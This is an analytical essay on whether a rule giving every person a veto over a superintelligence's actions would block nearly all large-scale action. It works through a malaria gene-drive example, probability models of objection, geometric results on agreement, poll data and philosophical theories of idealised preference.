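# Why a universal individual veto blocks almost every large-scale action

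## The veto rule and the argument against it

Under a universal individual veto, any one person can stop a proposed action by objecting to it. The idea comes up in discussions of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI could remake everyone's life, and people would like a guarantee that it will not sacrifice them to somebody else's plan. Critics object that among billions of people someone will oppose nearly anything, so the AI would do almost nothing of consequence, and people would go on suffering harms it could have ended.

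Malaria is a good test case. It killed 610,000 people in 2024, out of 282 million cases, according to Global Issues' *Malaria* (2025). Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, is working on a gene drive, a genetic modification that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. The method, according to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*, is to release modified males that mate with wild females. The modification leaves females unable to produce eggs, so fewer breed in each generation, and in laboratory cages the population collapses.

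Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild. Target Malaria hopes to run field trials by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Burkina Faso's government suspended the project's work there in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a Burkinabe coalition that monitors biotechnology, wants a moratorium on the research because shrinking the mosquito population could have unpredictable environmental consequences.

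Suppose that a superintelligence had perfected such an insect, had good reason to expect that releasing it would end malaria, and could act only if no human being objected. Tapsoba could stop the release in Burkina Faso, and also in Uganda, Nigeria and everywhere else, by objecting, without having to persuade anybody. So could somebody in Norway who has never been near a malarial mosquito but dislikes the idea of wiping out a species.

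Bed nets and vaccines don't raise this difficulty, because one family can refuse them and its neighbours can still use them. Newer versions of these tools helped to prevent about a million deaths in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's news release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* lists among the advantages of a gene drive that it covers hard-to-reach places and needs no change in anyone's behaviour. For the same reasons, nobody living there can opt out.

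Research ethics has so far stopped well short of giving everyone a veto. *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* argues that researchers may need an individual's consent in particular circumstances, such as when they take that person's blood. In *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, Singh (2019) sees a need for careful work on what researchers owe to people whom a release could affect but whom nobody asked.

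### Versions of the rule

A universal veto sits at one end of a scale. Write *n* for the number of people with a say and *k* for the number who must agree before a proposal passes. Any *n* − *k* + 1 people can then block it by withholding agreement. For a world of eight billion:

| Rule | Must agree (*k*) | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4,000,000,001 | 4,000,000,000 |
| 99 percent | 7,920,000,000 | 80,000,001 |
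| All but 8,000 people | 7,999,992,000 | 8,001 |
| Everyone | 8,000,000,000 | 1 |

A rule that allows 8,000 dissenters requires agreement from 99.9999 percent of humanity, but a lone objector still cannot block an action under it. One person can block any action only when *k* equals *n*.

A universal veto is a unanimity rule, which can take a strict or a weaker form. The strict form requires everyone to agree, while the weaker form requires only that nobody object. The world's eight billion people include newborn babies and patients in comas, who cannot agree to anything, so the strict form would block every proposal even if nobody objected. A sensible defender of the universal veto will therefore mean the weaker form.

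Field researchers have used a mixture of the two. *Environmental factors influence the local establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes aegypti mosquitoes* describes a release in Vinh Luong, in central Vietnam, of mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue. The researchers asked the heads of 370 households for consent, and all of them gave it. The 828 household representatives who attended ten community meetings all approved as well. So unanimity happens, at least among several hundred neighbours. But the 370 households were a sample, each head answered for a whole family, and people outside the sample who stayed away from the meetings could not hold up the release by staying silent. The local authority gave the final approval.

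A veto could rest on a person's stated preference or on their extrapolated preference, meaning what they would want after learning more, thinking longer and reflecting on their own values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Fred's stated preference is for box A, but his extrapolated preference is for box B.

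The two kinds of veto would treat the mosquito objections differently. Tapsoba's worry is partly a prediction about ecology. News Ghana reports that, according to Imperial College researcher Federica Bernardini, environmental studies suggest the target mosquitoes are not keystone species in food chains. With better information, Tapsoba might drop the objection or turn out to have been right. Burkina Faso's appeal to scientific sovereignty is about who gets to decide, so findings about food chains don't bear on it.

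Extrapolation also removes most of the silence, because an AI that works out what each person would want on reflection has to reach some answer even for a newborn. "Everyone agrees" and "nobody objects" then give different results only when some people, fully informed, would not care either way.

### Why anyone would want a veto

The rule has most appeal as a check on a sovereign AI, a superintelligence that acts on its own judgement of its goal without waiting for instructions. The best-known goal proposed for such an AI is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would do what people now living would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. CEV's advocates still recommend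 including every living human, arguing that this is the obvious point on which quarrelling parties could settle (If Anyone Builds It, *Aligned to whom?*, footnote).

People will presumably still disagree about some things, so a design like this needs a way of combining their wishes, and the obvious way, majority voting, is dangerous. Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, imagines a 51 percent majority who agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. An AI that always picks the option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote would do it. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cares would drop the plan because persecuting half the country risks a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI would remove that risk.

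One remedy is to make the majority uncertain of winning. In the parliamentary version of CEV, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that any single ballot might decide the outcome. This gives a 49 percent minority something to bargain with. Cederborg (2023) pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that it also gives bargaining power to a handful of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else deserves torment. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment an AI can devise unless they get something in return. To avoid even a small chance of that punishment, the other delegates agree to a lesser one, which may still be appalling. People therefore gain more bargaining power by wanting more harm done to others.

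Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added to Arbital in 2023 and put numbers on it. Suppose 1 percent of people would make a hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, with zero standing for nothing at all. If the other 99 percent would all choose heaven for everybody, the lottery is worth this much to an ordinary person:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

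That is slightly worse than nothing, so the ordinary person does better to let the 1 percent have the entire future in exchange for being left alone. The same calculation applies to smaller groups if the threat is worse. A fraction *f* of the population can make the threat work once hell is more than (1 − *f*)/*f* times as bad as heaven is good. For a single fanatic among eight billion people, that is about eight billion times. Human preferences may not allow any outcome to be that bad, but Cederborg thinks a clever AI could find one. Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was more than enough reason to abandon the lottery as a starting point for bargaining.

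Giving each person a veto seems like the natural fix. People who can refuse their own torment don't have to bargain to avoid it, and a 51 percent majority can't override everyone else. The idea is also taken seriously outside AI. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made unanimity the benchmark in their theory of constitutions.

At least one published AI proposal comes close to the veto rule. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, the safety researcher davidad (2023) held that anyone planning to change the world's course with AI is obliged to propose something as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, compared with a chosen baseline. The words "as close as possible" allow a plan with a few losers, which a veto rule would not.

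Even a strict Pareto requirement would differ from a veto. People sometimes accept a loss out of generosity, or because they haven't noticed it, and they often object to things that do them no harm. How much the two rules differ depends on what counts as being worse off. A critical comment under davidad's list gives the example of relieving a heretic's agony without affecting anybody else. If a fanatic's wishes about heretics count as part of the fanatic's well-being, relieving that agony fails the Pareto test.

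Cederborg's own proposed fix is much narrower than a universal veto. The AI would count a preference about a person only if the preference expressed concern for that person's well-being or the person approved of counting it. This shields people from those who wish them harm, without giving anyone a general power to stop a release of mosquitoes.

### The argument

The case against the universal veto can be set out in six steps.

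1. Any large-scale action affects nearly everyone.
2. Among billions of people, someone will object to it.
3. Under the rule, one objection stops the action.
4. So the AI does almost nothing on a large scale.
5. The default, meaning what happens when no proposal passes, then governs, and the default has victims too.
6. No neutral line between acting and not acting excuses that result.

The opening claim, about how many people an action affects, is factual, but the argument depends on it less than it seems to. If everyone on Earth holds a veto, even someone the action doesn't affect can block it, as the Norwegian example shows. The claim helps answer people who would give the veto only to those affected, because something like a billion people could still veto a gene drive released across Africa.

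If only one person in a million objected to a proposal, about 8,000 people worldwide would still object. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect more objectors when the proposal is ambitious. He suggests that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and that something in any good future is bound to horrify people alive today because things will have got better. His example concerns people as they are, so it is a stronger argument against a veto based on stated preferences than against one based on extrapolated preferences. Cederborg makes the stronger claim that, for a large group, anything a powerful AI might do, "including inaction", leaves someone worse off, so an AI restricted to Pareto improvements would have no permitted options. Cederborg presents this as nearly obvious and does not measure it. The 370 willing households in Vinh Luong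 show that objection is not inevitable in a small group, so the argument depends mainly on the size of the population.

A universal individual veto lets any one person block an action by objecting, so it would stop almost every large-scale action. Small actions would be blocked less often because fewer people object to them, but the rule still covers them. A stranger could veto the delivery of one bed net.

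Yudkowsky ran into a mild form of the same problem in 2004, with rules far less strict than a universal veto. His first sketch of CEV made it easier to block things than to bring them about, so a strong wish held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. Two days later he worried that such rules created too much inertia and might "require unrealistic unanimity" before anyone could replace them with better ones, so he demoted them to features that humanity might choose to adopt later.

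The claim about the default is partly factual and partly moral. If the mosquito release would have ended malaria at once, and annual deaths stayed at their 2024 level, each year of delay would mean about 610,000 deaths. That is an upper bound, since no real release would work overnight. Counting those deaths against the rule is a moral judgement. The people who die could have vetoed the release but not the disease. A veto rule avoids Cederborg's empty list of options only because it allows inaction without anyone's consent.

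Whether that exemption is fair is entirely a moral question. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. On that view, an AI that releases the insects and ruins someone's livelihood has wronged that person, while an AI that leaves malaria alone has wronged nobody. Someone who holds this view can accept that the veto would stop nearly everything and still defend it. Someone who thinks a superintelligence is responsible for what it allows as well as what it does will find the rule hard to accept even if it blocks only some large-scale actions, because blocking one cure is enough to let a great many people die.

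## How the chance of an objection grows with the number of people

Suppose that each person objects to a proposal with probability *p*, the objection rate, and that one person's objection makes nobody else's more or less likely. A given person lets the proposal through with probability 1 − *p*. Two people both let it through with probability (1 − *p*)², and for *n* people the chance that nobody objects is

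(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

The approximation is very good when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is then almost exactly −*p*. The product *pn* is the expected number of objectors. If that number is 1, the proposal has a 37 percent chance of passing. The chance falls to 5 percent if the number is 3, and to about one in 22,000 if it is 10.

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. For a proposal to have even odds of facing no objection, *pn* must equal the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. That puts *p* at 8.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one objector per 12 billion people, more than the world has. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting, the chance that nobody would object is one in a number with more than 3,500 digits.

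| Objection rate | Group size at which the odds are even | Expected objectors among 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 82 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 820,000 |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 8,200 |
| 1 in a billion | 690 million | 8 |
| 1 in 12 billion | 8.2 billion | 0.7 |

A proposal that 99 percent of people accept has about an even chance of unanimous approval in a hamlet of 69 people and almost none in a city. The unanimous approval of a mosquito release in Vinh Luong is therefore weak evidence that the whole world would agree to one. If none of *N* randomly chosen people objects, the objection rate could be as high as about 3/*N*, since at that rate 5 percent of samples would contain no objectors. For the 828 household representatives who approved the release at community meetings, 3/*N* is 0.36 percent, which would be about 30 million objectors among 8.2 billion people.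 The representatives who came to the meetings also weren't a random sample.

For any given average rate of objection, the chance that nobody objects is highest when everyone has the same rate, so it doesn't help if some people are more easygoing than others. If half of humanity would never object and the other half objected at a rate of two in a million, the average would still be one in a million and the expected number of objectors would still be 8,200.

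### When people object together

The weakest assumption here is that people object independently of one another. People read the same news, belong to the same churches, and react to the same proposal. Kirsch points out in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* that voters don't decide at random. They respond to a proposal according to what they believe and know, so the randomness lies in which proposal comes up. Billions of people would object to a ban on music, while perhaps hardly anyone would object to deflecting an asteroid headed for Earth.

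*Voting Power* (2012) describes two models that Straffin proposed for measuring how often a single voter decides an outcome. In the independence model, votes behave like separate coin tosses. In the homogeneity model, all voters share the same probability of voting yes, and that probability varies from one vote to the next. Kirsch generalises this shared probability into a "common belief", a number *Z* between −1 and 1. Once *Z* is fixed, each person independently votes yes with probability (1 + *Z*)/2, so everyone votes yes when *Z* is 1 and no when it is −1. Across many proposals, though, any two people's votes are positively correlated unless *Z* is always zero. Kirsch gives the example of a country with a strong Catholic majority, where opinions about abortion may be correlated while opinions about speed limits are not.

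*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) found that in American and European elections, a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. If votes were independent coin tosses, the chance would shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the paper rejected that model. Elections are not vetoes, but this result is a good reason not to rest the case against a veto on the assumption that people decide independently.

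The chance that nobody objects can be far higher when people's objections are correlated. If each of *n* people decided by tossing a coin, that chance would be 1 in 2ⁿ, and for 8.2 billion people 2ⁿ has about 2.5 billion digits. If everyone instead shares one objection rate *p*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those rates. This is 1/(*n* + 1), or about one in 8.2 billion. Each person still objects half the time on average, but about one proposal in 8.2 billion has an objection rate so low that it probably gets through.

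Even Kirsch's model is unfair to a benevolent AI, because it assumes that a proposal and its exact opposite are equally likely to come up. Averaged over proposals, a person is therefore as likely to vote yes as no. An AI that wanted to help people would propose curing malaria much more often than spreading it, so a fairer model needs objection rates that vary between proposals but are usually low.

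The beta distribution is convenient for this. It is a family of curves for a quantity between 0 and 1, with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. The curve's height at an objection rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and the average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Averaging (1 − *p*)ⁿ over this curve gives the chance that nobody objects:

Γ(*a* + *b*) Γ(*b* + *n*) / [Γ(*b*) Γ(*a* + *b* + *n*)] ≈ [Γ(*a* + *b*)/Γ(*b*)] × *n*^(−*a*)

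Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The approximation holds when *n* is large. The chance of passing now falls as a power of the population instead of exponentially, at a rate that depends on *a*. When *a* is small, many proposals draw almost no objections. Multiplying the population by ten divides the chance of passing by 10 when *a* is 1, but only by about 1.26 when *a* is 0.1.

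Two cases with the same average objection rate, 1 percent, can have very different pass rates. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 99, the factor in front of *n*^(−*a*) is 99, and dividing it by 8.2 billion gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so about one proposal in 83 million passes. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 9.9, the factor is about 1.25 and *n*^(−0.1) is about 0.10, so roughly 13 percent of proposals pass.

| | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
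|---|---|---|
| Average objection rate | 1% | 1% |
| Proposals with a rate below 1 in 100 | 63% | 82% |
| Proposals with a rate below 1 in a million | 0.01% | 33% |
| Proposals with a rate below 1 in 8.2 billion | 0.0000012% | 13% |
| Proposals to which nobody objects | 0.0000012% | 13% |

The bottom two rows match because a proposal passes only when its objection rate is below roughly one in the world's population. The pass rate is therefore the share of proposals with virtually no objectors, and the average objection rate hardly affects it. A proposal fails whether 1 percent or 40 percent of people oppose it.

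So the simple formula at the start of this section proves only that a universal veto blocks every proposal with more than a tiny objection rate, not that it blocks nearly every proposal. Someone who believes that 13 percent of an AI's large-scale proposals would have no opponents can accept the arithmetic and still like the rule.

There is little reason to believe it, though. Most proposals that nobody would mind, such as moving a pebble on Mars, are of no consequence. The Beta(0.1, 9.9) curve also allows objection rates arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose instead that one person in a billion objects to whatever an AI proposes, perhaps because of a religious conviction or a settled distrust of machines. Then every proposal faces about eight such objectors on average, and none has more than about a 0.03 percent chance of passing, whatever the shape of the curve. If even one person is certain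 to refuse everything, the chance is zero. Such people might change their minds after learning more and reflecting, but as people are now, there is almost certainly at least one.

An AI could respond to an objection by trying another proposal. If 13 percent of proposals pass, it would need about eight attempts on average to find one that does. If one in 83 million passes, the search would be long, but a superintelligence might manage it if it could predict objections without putting 83 million proposals to the whole of humanity. Repeated attempts would fail if even one person refused everything. They might work if people objected only to particular features of particular plans, and an AI that knew what everyone wanted could design a plan around their wishes instead of guessing.

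### Designing a plan that suits everyone

Suppose a plan has *d* parts that the AI can adjust separately. For a mosquito release, these might include the place, the number of insects and the speed at which the modification spreads. Any change from the present is then an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, and each person has an arrow pointing in the direction of change they would like best. Suppose also that people accept a plan if its arrow is less than 90 degrees from their own and object otherwise, since a plan within 90 degrees moves things at least partly in the direction they want. Is there any plan that everyone accepts?

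With one adjustable part the answer is yes only if everybody wants to move it the same way. With two parts, all the arrows must fit inside one half of a circle. In general they must all lie on the same side of some flat boundary through the starting point. J. G. Wendel worked out in 1962 how likely this is when the arrows are random:

2^(−(*n*−1)) × [C(*n*−1, 0) + C(*n*−1, 1) + … + C(*n*−1, *d*−1)]

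C(*n*−1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n* − 1. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026) give the precise conditions in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*. Reversing any set of people's arrows must leave the probabilities unchanged, and no *d* of the arrows may be linearly dependent (in two dimensions, no two may lie along the same line). The arrows don't have to be fully independent of one another.

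The formula comes from counting. In an example with ten people and a plan with two adjustable parts, each person's arrow lies along a fixed line, and a coin toss decides which way it points, so there are 1,024 equally likely combinations. A boundary at right angles to each arrow separates the plans that person accepts from those they reject. The ten boundaries pass through one point and cut the plane into 20 wedges. The plans inside a wedge suit all ten people in exactly one combination, a different one for each wedge. So 20 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 2 percent, have a plan that everyone accepts.

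More adjustable parts make agreement easier, because the boundaries cut a space with more dimensions into more regions. With five parts, the ten boundaries make 512 regions and the chance of agreement is exactly 50 percent. With one part, they make two regions and the chance is 0.2 percent. If people join the group one at a time, agreement breaks down on average when person number 2*d* + 1 arrives, where *d* is the number of adjustable parts. For a plan with two parts, that is the fifth person.

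*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates Wendel's result in terms of coin tosses. The chance that some plan with *d* adjustable parts suits all *n* people equals the chance of getting at most *d* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 fair tosses. For ten people and five parts, that means at most four heads in nine tosses, which is exactly as likely as five or more. Even odds therefore require half as many adjustable parts as people, or 4.1 billion parts for humanity.

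Tikhomirov (2023), in *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin*, shows that almost certain agreement gives way to almost certain disagreement in a narrow band around *n*/*d* = 2. With 8.2 billion people and 4.1 billion parts, the chance of agreement is 50 percent, and removing 100,000 parts would cut it to between 1 and 2 percent. Tikhomirov also shows that nearly the same formula holds for people with much cruder preferences, who care only whether each part goes up or down.

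A release of mosquitoes has perhaps a few dozen parts, not billions, and everyone living in the area gets the same insects. Payments tailored to each person would supply the missing parts, but they bring difficulties of their own.

Wendel's assumption about reversed arrows is much too pessimistic for a case like malaria, because it implies that a change in any direction is as likely to displease a person as to please them. Half of humanity would then be expected to oppose ending the disease. Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, cite a theorem by Wagner and Welzl showing that this evenly balanced case is the least favourable to agreement when people's arrows are independent draws from a smooth distribution. Wendel's figure is therefore a minimum, and a shared interest can raise the chance of agreement far above it.

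The group size at which agreement becomes unlikely depends on the least unpopular direction of change, meaning the one with the fewest opponents. Let *α* be the share of people who oppose it. Hayakawa and colleagues prove, without assuming symmetry, that the chance that some plan suits everyone falls to 1/2 at a group size between 1/(2*α*) and (3*d* + 1)/*α*. Once the group reaches 3*d*/*α* people, the chance is below 1/2^*d*.

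Suppose that even the best direction has one opponent in a million, and that a plan has 100 adjustable parts. The chance that the AI can find a version with no objections falls to one half somewhere between 500,000 and 301 million people. From 300 million people onwards, it is below one in 10³⁰. The range is wide because the AI chooses its plan after learning what everyone wants, so it can adjust the plan to suit the particular people who would object. With enough adjustable parts, it could in principle avoid objections from thousands of them. For a world of 8.2 billion people, however, this theorem leaves almost no chance for plans with between a few dozen and about 2,700 parts, even at an objection rate far lower than any government sees.

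In a well-run society *α* might be much larger. Caplin and Nalebuff's *Aggregation and Social Choice* (1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can beat the average voter's favourite outcome if it needs a 64 percent majority to win. If a society had already reached that outcome, at least 36 percent of people would fail to support any given change, and a little over eight people per adjustable part would be enough to make universal agreement unlikely. The veto would do the least damage there, because the existing arrangement would already be a decent compromise. A place with endemic malaria is a long way from anyone's favourite outcome, so changes with a very small *α* are conceivable, though the geometry doesn't determine whether *α* is small enough for everyone to agree.

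### How low do objection rates go?

In March 2013 the Falkland Islands voted on whether to remain a British overseas territory. Argentina invaded the islands in 1982 and still claims them. Of 1,518 ballots, 1,513 said yes and three said no. It would be hard to find conditions more favorable to unanimity, because the electorate was tiny, felt strongly about the issue, had an external opponent, and was voting on whether to leave things as they were. Even so, 0.2 percent objected. For a world of 8.2 billion people to have even odds of no objections, the rate would have to be more than 20 million times lower. At the Falklands rate, 16 million people would object.

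The Guardian reported that at least one of the No votes may have come from somebody who wanted full independence rather than Argentine rule. A postal survey of the islanders in 1986 had offered more choices, and 32 of the 901 people who gave valid answers picked something other than British sovereignty. Fifteen of them wanted independence, three wanted Argentine rule, three wanted a United Nations trusteeship and eleven wanted something else. Not all of them would have vetoed British sovereignty, since people can accept an option that isn't their first choice. But the survey shows that a group that looks united from outside can contain dissenters who want different things, so a concession to one would be no use to another.

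Of the other two ballots in 2013, one was blank and one was invalid. On the invalid ballot, the voter had ticked Yes and put a cross beside No, apparently to make the same point twice. Officials could see what the voter meant but rejected the ballot because the instructions forbade marking both boxes. They also examined another 20 to 30 ballots with odd marks in the Yes box and accepted them. If people worldwide made odd marks at that rate, there would be over 100 million doubtful ballots. These would matter little under majority rule, but under a universal veto each one might decide the result. Some person or machine would need the authority to decide which objections were real, and would then hold much of the power that the veto was supposed to spread around.

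Opinion polls also pick up careless and joking answers. If 3 percent of respondents clicked at random on a question with four possible answers, each answer would get 0.75 percent of the total from them alone. So when 1 percent of respondents take an unpopular position, very few respondents may sincerely hold it, and multiplying that percentage by the world's population can overstate the number of sincere objectors. This helps the veto's defenders less than it seems to, because a careless objection blocks a proposal just as a sincere one does unless somebody filters it out. An AI that worked from people's reflective wishes would presumably ignore slips and jokes, whatever it did about sincere objections.

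Polls can't identify the proposals that would survive a universal veto. In a sample of 1,000 people, a single respondent is 0.1 percent, so a proposal with 80,000 opponents worldwide would most likely show no objectors, the same result as a proposal with no opponents at all. To show with 95 percent confidence that the objection rate was low enough to give a proposal an even chance of drawing no objection, a pollster would have to poll roughly 35 billion people, more than four times the number alive, and find no objectors. In practice, finding out whether a proposal would survive requires asking everyone, or having an AI that can predict every person's answer almost without error.

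Polls are more useful for questions where people disagree about which way to go. In October 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who said "too slowly" at 2 percent, and another 16 percent were not sure. YouGov (2026) put the "too slowly" share at 1 percent in a poll that ended on June 1.

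The highest of these three figures for the smallest group is eight times the lowest, which is another sign of how badly polls measure small minorities. Part of the gap may come from wording, or from whether people could say they weren't sure. If the lowest figure is right and everyone in that group meant their answer, more than two million American adults think AI is moving too slowly. Telling a pollster so takes little effort, and many of them might not bother to veto a slowdown. But it would pass only if none of them vetoed it, and no one who thinks the pace is about right did either. A proposal to speed AI up would face objections from a far larger group. If everyone could veto both proposals, AI would continue at its present pace, which 27 percent of people in the Associated Press-NORC poll, 22 percent in YouGov's and 19 percent in Pew Research Center's consider about right.

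## Whether better-informed people would still object

Polls record what people say now, and many would say something else if they knew more. An AI that went by extrapolated preferences would drop any objection that a person would give up on reflection, but it would also add new ones. Most people have never thought about gene drives. If an AI worked out what each of them would conclude after hearing every argument, it would find objectors who would never have bothered to speak up, or who hadn't noticed that the plan would make them worse off. Whether the total number of objections falls depends on why people object.

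### Sources of objection

| Source | Example from a mosquito release | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Error or noise | Someone misreads the question or says no as a joke | Disappears |
| False belief | Someone thinks the modified insects make people sterile | Disappears |
| Self-interest | A maker of bed nets expects to lose sales | Usually remains |
| Attachment to a place or way of life | A family doesn't want outsiders altering the wetland where it has always fished | Often remains |
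| Moral or religious conviction | Someone thinks people have no right to wipe out a species | Disputed |

People often object from a mixture of motives, and they can be wrong about their own. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of goodness, but who would drop the idea on discovering how much of it came from bitterness towards people who wear them. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated preference is to leave Steve alone.

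Better information would do little to change the bed-net maker's objection, since the maker would only become more certain of the loss. Payment might help, but that is a separate question from whether the objection rests on a mistake. Objections based on attachment can be just as well informed. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can have good reason to keep a valuable thing that exists even when they could replace it with something better. Cederborg imagines somebody who cares deeply about how an AI treats a particular historic monument. Other people may care just as deeply and want the opposite, without anyone having made a factual error.

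### What an informed self would want

Philosophers used idealised people to define what is good long before anyone proposed building an AI around them. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, has no personal stake and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human. Such an observer would never object out of self-interest.

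Full-information theories fit a veto more closely because they idealise each person separately, and a veto belongs to a particular person who does have interests. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller named Lonnie feels wretched and longs for milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

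Idealisation looks easy in cases like Lonnie's because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it. Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He accepted that some desires instilled in early childhood might survive such exposure, however people acquired them. Many religious convictions begin in early childhood, so objections based on them might survive too.

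Michael Smith was more hopeful. He argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that when people talk about reasons for action, they presuppose that fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances. He accepted that if they would not, there would be no such reasons. His claim is about what our concepts require, so it gives only limited grounds for predicting that people would agree. David Sobel replied in 1999 that Smith had not shown that they would.

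It isn't clear that each person has a single fully informed self. To compare life as a monk with life as a soldier, you would need to know what each is like from the inside, and having lived one changes how the other seems. Sobel and Connie Rosati both raised this problem in the 1990s. If the order of experiences or arguments affects a person's conclusions, there may be several fully informed versions of that person who disagree. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argued that the conclusions depend on which idealising procedure you choose, and that there may be no fact about which procedure is right.

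Yudkowsky calls the unpredictability of an extrapolated preference "spread". His design gives unpredictable preferences less influence, but a veto is either used or not, so it can't be weighted this way. If Ali Tapsoba, who campaigns against gene drives in Burkina Faso, would object after hearing the arguments in one order but not in another, whoever picks the order decides whether the mosquitoes are released.

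A further question is why what a person would want if better informed should override what they actually want. David Enoch pointed out in 2005 that we normally trust a judgement made under better conditions because it is more likely to match some independent fact. If what is good for a person is just what that person wants, there is no independent fact to match. Sobel answered in 2009 that information lets people respond to what an option is really like instead of to a false picture of it. This answer works well for Lonnie but is less convincing for a person who has heard all the arguments and still says no.

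Yudkowsky thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it" for human helpers, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of meddling in each other's lives for their own good. He would let an AI go further. But someone who says "no" and learns that their better-informed self has said "yes" will not feel that they have a veto. A rule based on extrapolated preferences reduces the number of objections partly by taking away people's power to object.

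### Would informed people agree?

One argument for convergence is that many moral disputes are really about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences for society. An AI that could settle the facts would end their dispute. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. According to Arbital, nearly everyone would probably want not to be turned into paperclips, however far their views were extrapolated, even if they never agreed about pizza toppings. Arbital's view is that a method of extrapolation would be suspect if it failed to find even that much agreement.

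Agreement from nearly everyone would be enough for coherent extrapolated volition, but under a universal veto a single objection can block an action. The philosopher David Benatar has argued for decades that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if humanity died out. He has read the objections and answered them at length, so it is hard to assume that reflection would lead everyone to want humanity to continue. Benatar might still let an AI deflect an asteroid, since he also thinks that death is bad for people who already exist.

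Forethought doubts that present agreement will last. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people who disagree about what makes life worth living can all support it. Once everyone is healthy, they have to decide what to do with their health. Someone who values pleasure above all might want to become a mind that feels only unvarying bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences might regard that as a disaster, because such a mind would have almost no preferences.

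Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage in 1890, when the American government was putting heavy pressure on the church to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This pressure would weaken if advanced technology let communities live without one another's trade or goodwill.

Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. If their steps were random and unrelated, the typical distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps would put them ten times further apart. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, and a superintelligence could let each person do the equivalent of millions of years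 of it.

The comparison assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. If there are moral truths that good reasoning tends to find, more reflection brings people's views closer together. Forethought thinks convergence is more likely in that case but still far from certain, because people who came to believe a strange and demanding moral truth might not want to act on it. If there are no such truths, people start from different intuitions and follow different rules for weighing them, and correcting their factual mistakes doesn't remove those differences.

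People tend to expect that reflection will vindicate their own side. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to worry about their own errors. They would advise an atheist building an AI to work out what everybody would want if they knew more and thought longer, confident that everybody would then embrace Islam. Yudkowsky would accept the same procedure but hope for a different result. Both can agree to it because neither knows the result, so their agreement is little evidence that their better-informed selves would agree.

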